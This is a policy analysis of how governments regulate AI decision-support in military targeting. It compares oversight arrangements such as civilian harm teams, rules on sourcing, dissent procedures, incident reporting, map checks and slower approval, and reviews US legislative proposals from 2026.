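| REAIM declaration | Nobody | Yes, as part of military AI | No rule among its reported principles |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Only within weapon systems | Its clause on human judgement names none |
| NSPM-11 | US national security agencies | Yes | Nothing |
| JSP 936 | UK defence staff | Yes | No rule in the ethical principles behind it |
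| NATO principles | Nobody in law | Yes | Nothing |

#### The UN and REAIM

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole, which affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of an AI system. The United States voted for it. A year later, the United States, Russia and Israel were among the five states that voted against the next resolution, which passed with 167 votes in favour, according to the United Nations. The US delegation objected that the resolution could lead towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the resulting talks, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first of their kind under the UN.

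Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for longer, but a treaty might not cover Maven as long as a person approves each strike. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for negotiations on rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But the talks work by consensus, so one state can block a result. On 21 November they ended with an agreement to continue until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, as the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports.

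Support for REAIM has fallen. More than 60 countries endorsed the outcome of its 2024 summit in Seoul, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school. The Spanish list of endorsements for the 2026 summit has 45 countries, including Britain but neither the United States nor China. The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. REAIM's Global Commission of experts covers all military AI but can only advise governments.

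#### The United States

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Software that recommends a target to a person falls outside the directive unless it is part of such a weapon. That boundary is hard to draw for a platform like Palantir's, which can send an approved target directly to a weapon.

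President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum covers AI throughout national security work, including decision support. It calls for faster adoption, rigorous testing and a clear chain of command, but contains no rule on what information a targeting decision must be based on.

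A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of AI decision-support systems. He also asked which civilian harm specialists were working on the risks of those systems.

Congress could turn the directive's wording into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be harder for a defence secretary to change than a directive, but it would not settle whether an officer who reads only a two-line summary has exercised an appropriate level of judgement.

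The Pentagon also has six tenets of responsible AI from 2021, which cover decision support but are guidance rather than rules. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

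#### Britain and NATO

JSP 936 puts into practice the British defence ministry's five ethical principles for AI, which include responsibility, understanding and reliability. NATO's six principles are similar but add lawfulness and traceability, the ability to trace how a system reached its result. Traceability would help an analyst see that three feeds repeat one old label, but it would not require anyone to look for a fourth source.

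When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that commanders have to decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. The ICRC's 2025 recommendation uses almost the same words. The British declaration protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it also makes a decision based on one system's output hard to defend if a conflicting report was reasonably available. Neither text defines how much effort a commander must make to find sources the command does not already have.

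## Which working arrangements could keep local knowledge in the decision?

A duty to consult every reasonably available source has little effect unless it is somebody's job to look for them. Armed forces have tried several ways to organise this work, and researchers and legislators have proposed others.

| Arrangement | Who acts, and when | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian harm mitigation team | Specialists in a command, before and after strikes | Nobody has studied the civilians around a target |
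| Regional and language experts | Advisers in a headquarters or brigade, at every stage | Staff misread ordinary behaviour |
| Rules on sources | Analysts, when they create, use or renew a target record | Old or copied data look like fresh confirmation |
| Structured dissent | A red team or a junior analyst, at any stage | Senior officers ignore an objection |
| Training and incident records | Instructors before use, and AI officers after a mistake | Users trust software too much, and units repeat errors |
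| Automated map checks | Software, at set points in the targeting process | Staff overlook a public fact |
| Slower approval | The commander, when information is thin | Forces strike before an answer arrives |

Most of the evidence on whether they work comes from before-and-after comparisons and the opinions of people who used them.

### Why one approval at the end is weak

A person who approves every strike may see only the targets and facts that earlier stages selected, even if "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026 (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, 2026). Annett and Giordano point out that when software ranks and frames information, it narrows human judgement before the human gets involved. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) questions whether people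 have meaningful control if they approve a system's final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it.

In the compound example, the officer at the last screen sees four trucks, a militia phone number and a two-line summary. He can refuse the strike, but none of this suggests that he should. The analyst who first created the record could have seen that the map was six years old and asked for a newer source. A planner choosing the time of the attack could have asked when the families go out.

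Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and a reviewer catches half the mistakes that reach her. One review leaves ten mistakes. Three reviews in a row leave two or three if each reviewer looks at different evidence. If all three read the same database entry, the second and third will miss most of what the first missed, and nearly ten mistakes will remain.

More signatures therefore help only if each reviewer has something new to examine. They can do harm if each person assumes that someone else has checked the facts, which may have happened with the school in Minab. One remedy is to give each stage of review its own question, such as what the building is used for now, who else is nearby, and what has changed since the last look. Someone has to ask the last question shortly before the strike, because a correct report can go out of date, as the one about the mortar in Qaiyara did.

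### Civilian harm mitigation teams

The American teams grew out of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed in August 2022. Austin built on work by predecessors including James Mattis and Mark Esper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The plan placed specialists in operational commands and created a central office to train them and collect lessons.

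Before an attack, the team maps homes, schools, hospitals, and water and power systems, and works out how people move among them. It can then suggest a smaller weapon, a different angle or another time. The plan also called for red teams to challenge the identification of targets, to guard against the confirmation bias seen in the Kabul strike. After an attack, staff assess reports of civilian harm, including those from outside the military, and pass on what they learn.

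This work takes few staff by military standards. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the workforce was around 200 people before the cuts, about 30 of them at the central office. A workforce of 200 is one person for every 6,500 members of an active-duty force of 1.3 million.

Nobody has shown how many lives the teams saved. They existed at full strength for only about two years before Hegseth cut most of the posts. CERL, a centre for ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, says that harm mitigation makes operations more effective and that almost all combatant commanders endorse it. Their endorsement deserves some weight because any delay would affect their own operations, but it is evidence of their satisfaction rather than of results. The Pentagon could test the teams in an exercise by giving two groups of planners the same files on sites whose true use is known,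 assigning a team to one group, and comparing the mistakes each group catches and the hours it spends.

A team can also lack local knowledge. Specialists in Florida who study a town through images and public maps may know no more about the flour merchant than they could learn from the software. They would be more useful if they could send questions to people who know the town, such as former residents, interpreters and handlers with sources nearby.

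### Regional experts and the Human Terrain System

From 2007 to 2014, the US Army's Human Terrain System put teams of about five to nine people into brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan to give troops local knowledge. A team usually had a leader, one or more social scientists, and analysts who were supposed to know the language or the region. The teams interviewed residents and told the commander how local people lived, whom they trusted and what they needed.

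The first team went to Khost province in eastern Afghanistan in early 2007. In October of that year, David Rohde reported in *The New York Times* that the team had found an unusually large number of widows in one village. Their sons were under pressure to earn money and might join the insurgents for pay, so the team proposed job training for the widows. A sensor could have counted the young men leaving the village, but it would not have shown why they left.

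Colonel Martin Schweitzer, who commanded the brigade, told Rohde that its combat operations had fallen by 60% since the team arrived. The figure helped win support for the programme, but it came from a single brigade with no comparison group. Fighting in Afghanistan also varies with the season, and Schweitzer was making other changes, such as working more closely with Afghan officials.

The Pentagon had planned a trial of five teams. Commanders soon asked for 26, and the Army expanded the programme before evaluating the trial. Recruiters then struggled to find enough qualified people, and many of the social scientists they hired had never worked in the region and did not speak its languages. When the research organisation CNA assessed the programme for Congress in 2010, commanders' opinions of their teams varied, as might be expected when a brigade could get either a fluent specialist or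 someone who knew no more about the province than its own officers did.

Anthropologists objected on ethical grounds, and in October 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association called the programme an unacceptable use of anthropological expertise. Residents could not freely refuse an interview with someone who arrived alongside armed soldiers, and the interviewer could not promise that the brigade wouldn't use their answers to choose targets. People who had met a researcher in uniform might also take every other researcher for a spy. In 2009 a commission of the association concluded that such work was not a legitimate exercise of anthropology.

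The programme's leaders replied that the teams did not select targets and that better understanding would reduce violence. Both claims may have been true of most teams. But the team worked for the brigade, and once it told the staff who was related to whom, it had little control over how they used the information.

The work was also dangerous. Bombs killed two of the programme's social scientists, Michael Bhatia and Nicole Suveges, in 2008. A third, Paula Loyd, died in January 2009 after an Afghan man she was interviewing set her on fire.

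Ben Connable, a Marine officer, made a different criticism in *Military Review* in 2009. He argued that the armed forces already had people who could do this job, such as foreign area officers, who spend years learning a language and a region. He thought the teams drew money and attention away from these officers. An organisation that relies on contractors for local knowledge also loses that knowledge when their contracts end. The Army closed the programme in September 2014, saying that commanders no longer needed it as troops left Afghanistan. *USA Today* later put its cost at more than $700 million.

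The programme grew too fast and hired too many people without the right background, so its history does not show that regional experts are useless. It does give some guidance on how to organise them. A command could keep a few permanent experts who speak the language and let them question target files from their desks. They could point out, for example, that Saturday is a school day in Iran without interviewing anyone at gunpoint. When only a resident can answer a question, the expert could help a trained handler ask it under the rules that protect sources.

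### Rules on sources

An expert can't correct a mistake that isn't visible in the file. US intelligence agencies already have rules for showing where a judgement comes from. Intelligence Community Directive 206, first issued in 2007 after the intelligence failures over Iraq, requires analysts to cite their sources in finished reports. They must also describe anything that affects the quality of those sources, including the age of the information, the source's access and motives, and the chance of deception.

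A similar rule for targets would require each input to carry a short record of who or what made the original observation, on what date, and which later entries copied it. If a database entry, an image label and a language-model summary all came from one observation, the screen would show one source instead of three. A reader of the Minab file would then have seen that nobody had recorded a new observation of the building's use for years.

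A record that names a human source could get that person killed, but a handler could replace the name with a code that stays the same across reports. Analysts could then see that two reports came from the same person without learning who it is. The code still carries some danger, because someone who reads 20 reports from one person may work out who could have written them all. The register that links codes to names would have to stay with the staff who already protect sources.

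Governments could also require an independent source before an attack on certain targets. The rule should apply where a person is most likely to know something the sensors haven't detected, since some targets, such as missile launchers in a desert, may have no residents nearby. Suppose 120 of 1,000 targets are buildings in towns, and nobody has confirmed their use in the past year. Checking them at two hours each would take 240 hours, or two to three days for ten people working ten hours a day.

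If a rule required a *human* source in every such case, staff under pressure to complete the file might accept a paid tip or a rival's accusation, like the one Afghan officials blamed for the raid on Azizabad. An enemy could also protect its buildings by frightening the neighbours into silence. It would be safer to require recent evidence from an independent source, preferably a resident when the question is how a building is used or who occupies it. A target without such evidence would go to a more senior commander, with the gap stated at the top of the file.

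Old entries need a separate rule, because no one has a reason to open a record that looks complete. Each entry could have an expiry date, after which the software would remove the site from the list of approved targets until an analyst renewed the entry. If a command had 10,000 fixed sites and an analyst needed two hours for each, an annual review would take 20,000 hours, the work of about 12 full-time people. Reviewing sites in towns every year and remote bases every three years would take less time.

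Staff can meet a deadline without doing the work. Reviewers looked at the Minab site several times and left its label unchanged. The form should therefore require staff to state what evidence shows the building's present use and when someone collected that evidence, because a box confirming that the entry is still correct is easy to tick without checking.

*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, extends the idea to decisions, proposing that operators, commanders and legal advisers document what they decide in a form that outsiders can review. If such records had existed for Minab, investigators could have used them to establish who saw the warnings about old data, instead of depending on anonymous officials.

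### Objections that someone must answer

In Israel, Sergeant V's superiors read her warning and dismissed it, so good records would not have helped. Armies usually respond to this kind of failure by creating a red team, but Israel's red teams either shared the prevailing belief or challenged it and were ignored.

Hanauer and Connell describe a related weakness in the United States. In 2011 the Director of National Intelligence abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning, reasoning that every analyst was responsible for warning in their own field. Analysts receive little or no training in warning. Making everyone responsible avoids the danger that analysts will leave warning to one office, but it can also mean that nobody has time to do it. Hanauer and Connell found that Israel's dissenters had no place in any formal analytic process, so their seniors could dismiss a warning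 without explaining why.

An objection is harder to dismiss when somebody has to answer it. The US State Department has had a procedure for this, the Dissent Channel, since 1971. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy may write directly to the department's leaders, and its policy planning staff normally have to reply within 30 to 60 working days. In July 2021, about two dozen diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read the message and replied. The government fell in August. The channel had brought local knowledge to the department's leaders within days, but it did not require them to change the plan, and they had little time left to do so.

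A version for targeting would have to be faster. An analyst who doubted a target could attach an objection to the target's record, and the software would show it to everyone who opened the record. A named officer would have to answer the objection in writing before anyone approved the strike. In an emergency the commander could go ahead without an answer, but would have to sign a statement saying so. If analysts objected to 2% of 1,000 targets and each answer took half an hour, the procedure would take ten hours of officers' time.

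This arrangement would have addressed what happened in Minab more directly than any other, because the analyst's 2019 remark would have been attached to the target record and someone would have had to answer it before the strike.

The procedure would also need to protect junior staff, since an Israeli observer was threatened with a court martial for repeating her concerns. Someone outside the chain of command should count how many objections led to a change. If officers rejected every objection for several years, their answers would probably have become a formality. If they upheld most objections, the target list itself would need review.

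### Training, responsible-AI officers and incident records

An analyst will object only if she notices that something may be wrong. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), a report by Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), addresses this problem. It accepts that decision-support systems can help commanders see a situation more clearly and decide faster, but warns that the systems can fail when staff use them outside the conditions they were built for, when their data are biased, or when users trust them too much. It recommends a clear scope for each system, training for operators and commanders, responsible-AI officers, and records of incidents.

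Defining what a system is for comes first, because a trained operator can still use the wrong tool. A model that recognises tanks in open country has a defined task, and staff can measure how often it succeeds. Judging whether the compound is hostile is outside that task, because the answer depends on the merchant, the families and the watchman's brother.

An earlier CSET study, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), suggests that operators' habits matter as much as their training. It compared the US Army's use of Patriot batteries with the Navy's use of its Aegis air-defence system. The Army relied more on the automatic settings, while Navy crews kept closer control and adapted the system to each situation. The comparison favours the Navy's approach, but the ship that shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988 also had Aegis, and its crew used their control to reject a correct identification.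 Operators therefore need practice at recognising when the machine is right as well as when it is wrong.

A responsible-AI officer in a command could run those exercises, keep the list of approved uses, and receive complaints about the software. The officer would need authority to suspend a tool and should not report to the person whose performance depends on how many targets it produces. Finding such people may be difficult. The Government Accountability Office expects the Pentagon to leave the vacancies in its own responsible-AI office unfilled, according to the Arizona public radio station KJZZ. Officials working on AI projects told the auditors that if they could consult more people who knew the guidelines, they would follow them more closely.

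A system for recording incidents would cost less. Since 1976, pilots and air-traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, usually without punishment. Investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes. A military version should capture events like the one in 2026, when troops almost boarded a Chinese ship. The report would cover what the chatbot got wrong, why the format made the document convincing, and what made the officials look again.

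If a reporting form has a box for software faults but none for users who trusted a wrong answer because it looked correct, the statistics will not show over-reliance. The form could also ask whether a local source was available and whether anyone consulted that source. After a few hundred reports, a command would know how often its staff had failed to consult an available source.

### Automated checks against public maps

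Some checks are comparisons that need no judgement, but a tired person may forget to make them. Palantir has built a function, the Collateral Concern Check Framework, that searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine saw it at an exhibition in Washington. The function always uses the no-strike list, and the command may add other sources and repeat the check at several points in the process.

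Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir's engineers suggest adding phone-location data and recent photographs and videos from social media or aid groups. Another Palantir application, Target Workbench, can scan reports and images for signs of civilians. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each sign before it enters the check. This could bring a resident's published account into a process that would otherwise have left it out.

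The user chooses the radius of the search. The search area grows with the square of the radius, so going from 200 metres to 500 makes it 6.25 times as large. If an average target has one protected site within 200 metres, it would have about six within 500. For 1,000 targets, that means about 6,250 alerts, which would take one person about 208 hours to review at two minutes each. Staff who face that many alerts may start dismissing them, but with a small radius they may miss a hospital that the blast could reach.

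The software should also treat a school next to a target differently from a school *at* the target's coordinates. A school nearby calls for a smaller weapon or another time of day. If the school is at the coordinates, the target record is probably wrong, and the process should stop.

A map check would probably have found the Minab school, which had a website. It would miss the displaced families at the compound, because the only map still shows a customs depot and the families are not on any public list. Phone data might show that people sleep there, but not if the families share one phone or keep it switched off. "No concerns found" means only that the sources searched contain no warning. The screen should list those sources and how old they were, so that an officer does not take the message to mean that no civilians are present.

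### Slower approval, and the cost of delay

If a check reveals missing information, a commander can wait for someone to obtain it. This may take an hour for more drone surveillance, or a week for a handler to arrange a meeting with a source. A rule could require waiting when, for example, the target is a building in a town, the newest evidence of its use is more than a year old, and nobody nearby is in immediate danger.

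Afghanistan provides some evidence that restraint saves civilian lives. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, restricted air strikes on houses. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan and international forces in 2008 and 596 in 2009, a fall of 28%, although more foreign troops were arriving. The new rules covered only half of that year, and McChrystal also changed other practices, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to the restriction.

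Some of the caution harmed soldiers. On 8 September 2009, insurgents ambushed American and Afghan troops near the village of Ganjgal, and officers at the command post repeatedly failed to provide the artillery and air support the troops requested. Five Americans and several Afghans died. Some survivors blamed the new rules. Military investigators instead blamed the officers' poor leadership, but the two explanations overlap, because frightened or inattentive staff can apply a cautious rule in a situation it was never meant for.

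David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who helped run the air war in Afghanistan in 2001, argues against delay on military grounds. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early in the war the head of Central Command had to approve every bomb. American forces passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of the restrictions, and Deptula asks how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

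His question has no clear answer, because nobody knows what the Taliban would have done without Mullah Omar. But it is a fair question, since an enemy who survives may kill soldiers and civilians later. Investigators can identify people who die because of a strike more easily than those who die because of a delay.

Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force brigadier general, described a case in which waiting worked. In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16s above an American convoy when gunmen opened fire on it from buildings in an Afghan town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because the bombs would have destroyed the houses next door and the gunfire did not seem to be hurting anyone. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

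A calculation with invented numbers shows why the same rule can't suit every target. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a suspected rocket store is really a house with 15 people in it. An immediate strike would then kill 1.5 civilians on average, and an hour's check that caught half of such errors would save 0.75 lives. If there is a 5% chance that the store will supply an attack within that hour, and the attack would kill four people, waiting would lead to 0.2 deaths on average, so the check is worth making. But if crews are already loading the rockets and the chance of an attack is 60%, waiting would lead to 2.4 deaths on average, and the commander has good reason to strike.

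Deptula also doubts that the careful methods of counterinsurgency would suit a war with China. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, with many of the most important ones in bunkers far from civilians. This is a strong argument against asking about every target, but not against asking about buildings in towns. An anonymous Pentagon official told the magazine that fighting at speed greatly increases the risk to civilians.

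Staff can check fixed sites before a war starts, without delaying anyone, which removes much of the conflict between speed and care for those sites. Slower approval during a campaign is then necessary only for new targets and for sites where something has changed.

### The hearing of 16 September 2026 and the bills in Congress

Members of Congress took up several of these ideas in 2026. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body chaired by Democrat James McGovern and Republican Chris Smith, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

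Witnesses told the Commission that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Commission had asked them to identify gaps in the rules and opportunities for policymakers. It can't pass legislation. Senators had already introduced the main bills in May and June, and Just Security compares those bills.

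| Sponsor | What the bill would add |
|---|---|
| Adam Schiff | A named commander accountable for each engagement or type of engagement, and tests with realistic numbers of civilians present |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Extra human review when an AI system's output is uncertain or unusual |
| Mark Kelly | Records of targeting decisions, and a permanent civilian harm office |
| Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills and performance of military staff |
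| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Categories of AI systems according to how much human judgement each one needs |
| Elissa Slotkin | Bans on certain uses, including AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons |

Gillibrand's extra review comes closest to slowing approval when information is thin, but it depends on the software measuring its own uncertainty correctly. A system may report high confidence because it reads the same old label in three places. Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would make clear which commander to blame after a mistake, which might encourage that commander to ask more questions beforehand.

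None of the bills would require staff to consult a local source or assess how a particular AI system might harm civilians before they use it. Just Security adds that the bills focus on weapons and the final decision to use force, although AI can introduce errors much earlier, while staff are still developing targets. The bills also set no limit on the pace of operations. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, proposes a legal minimum time for decisions, but only for autonomous lethal attacks, so it would not slow an officer who approves Maven's suggestions one after another.

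The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, which combines parts of several proposals, would require staff to train in questioning and overriding AI systems and would create a store of incident reports. The House version also has an incident programme, and would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to decision-support software that recommends or materially influences the use of force. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, urged Congress to keep strong safeguards in the final text.

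The House narrowly passed its version in July. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version the same month to protest the war with Iran, and it had not advanced when Congress adjourned at the end of September, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Jack Reed, who wrote one of the AI bills with Coons, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).
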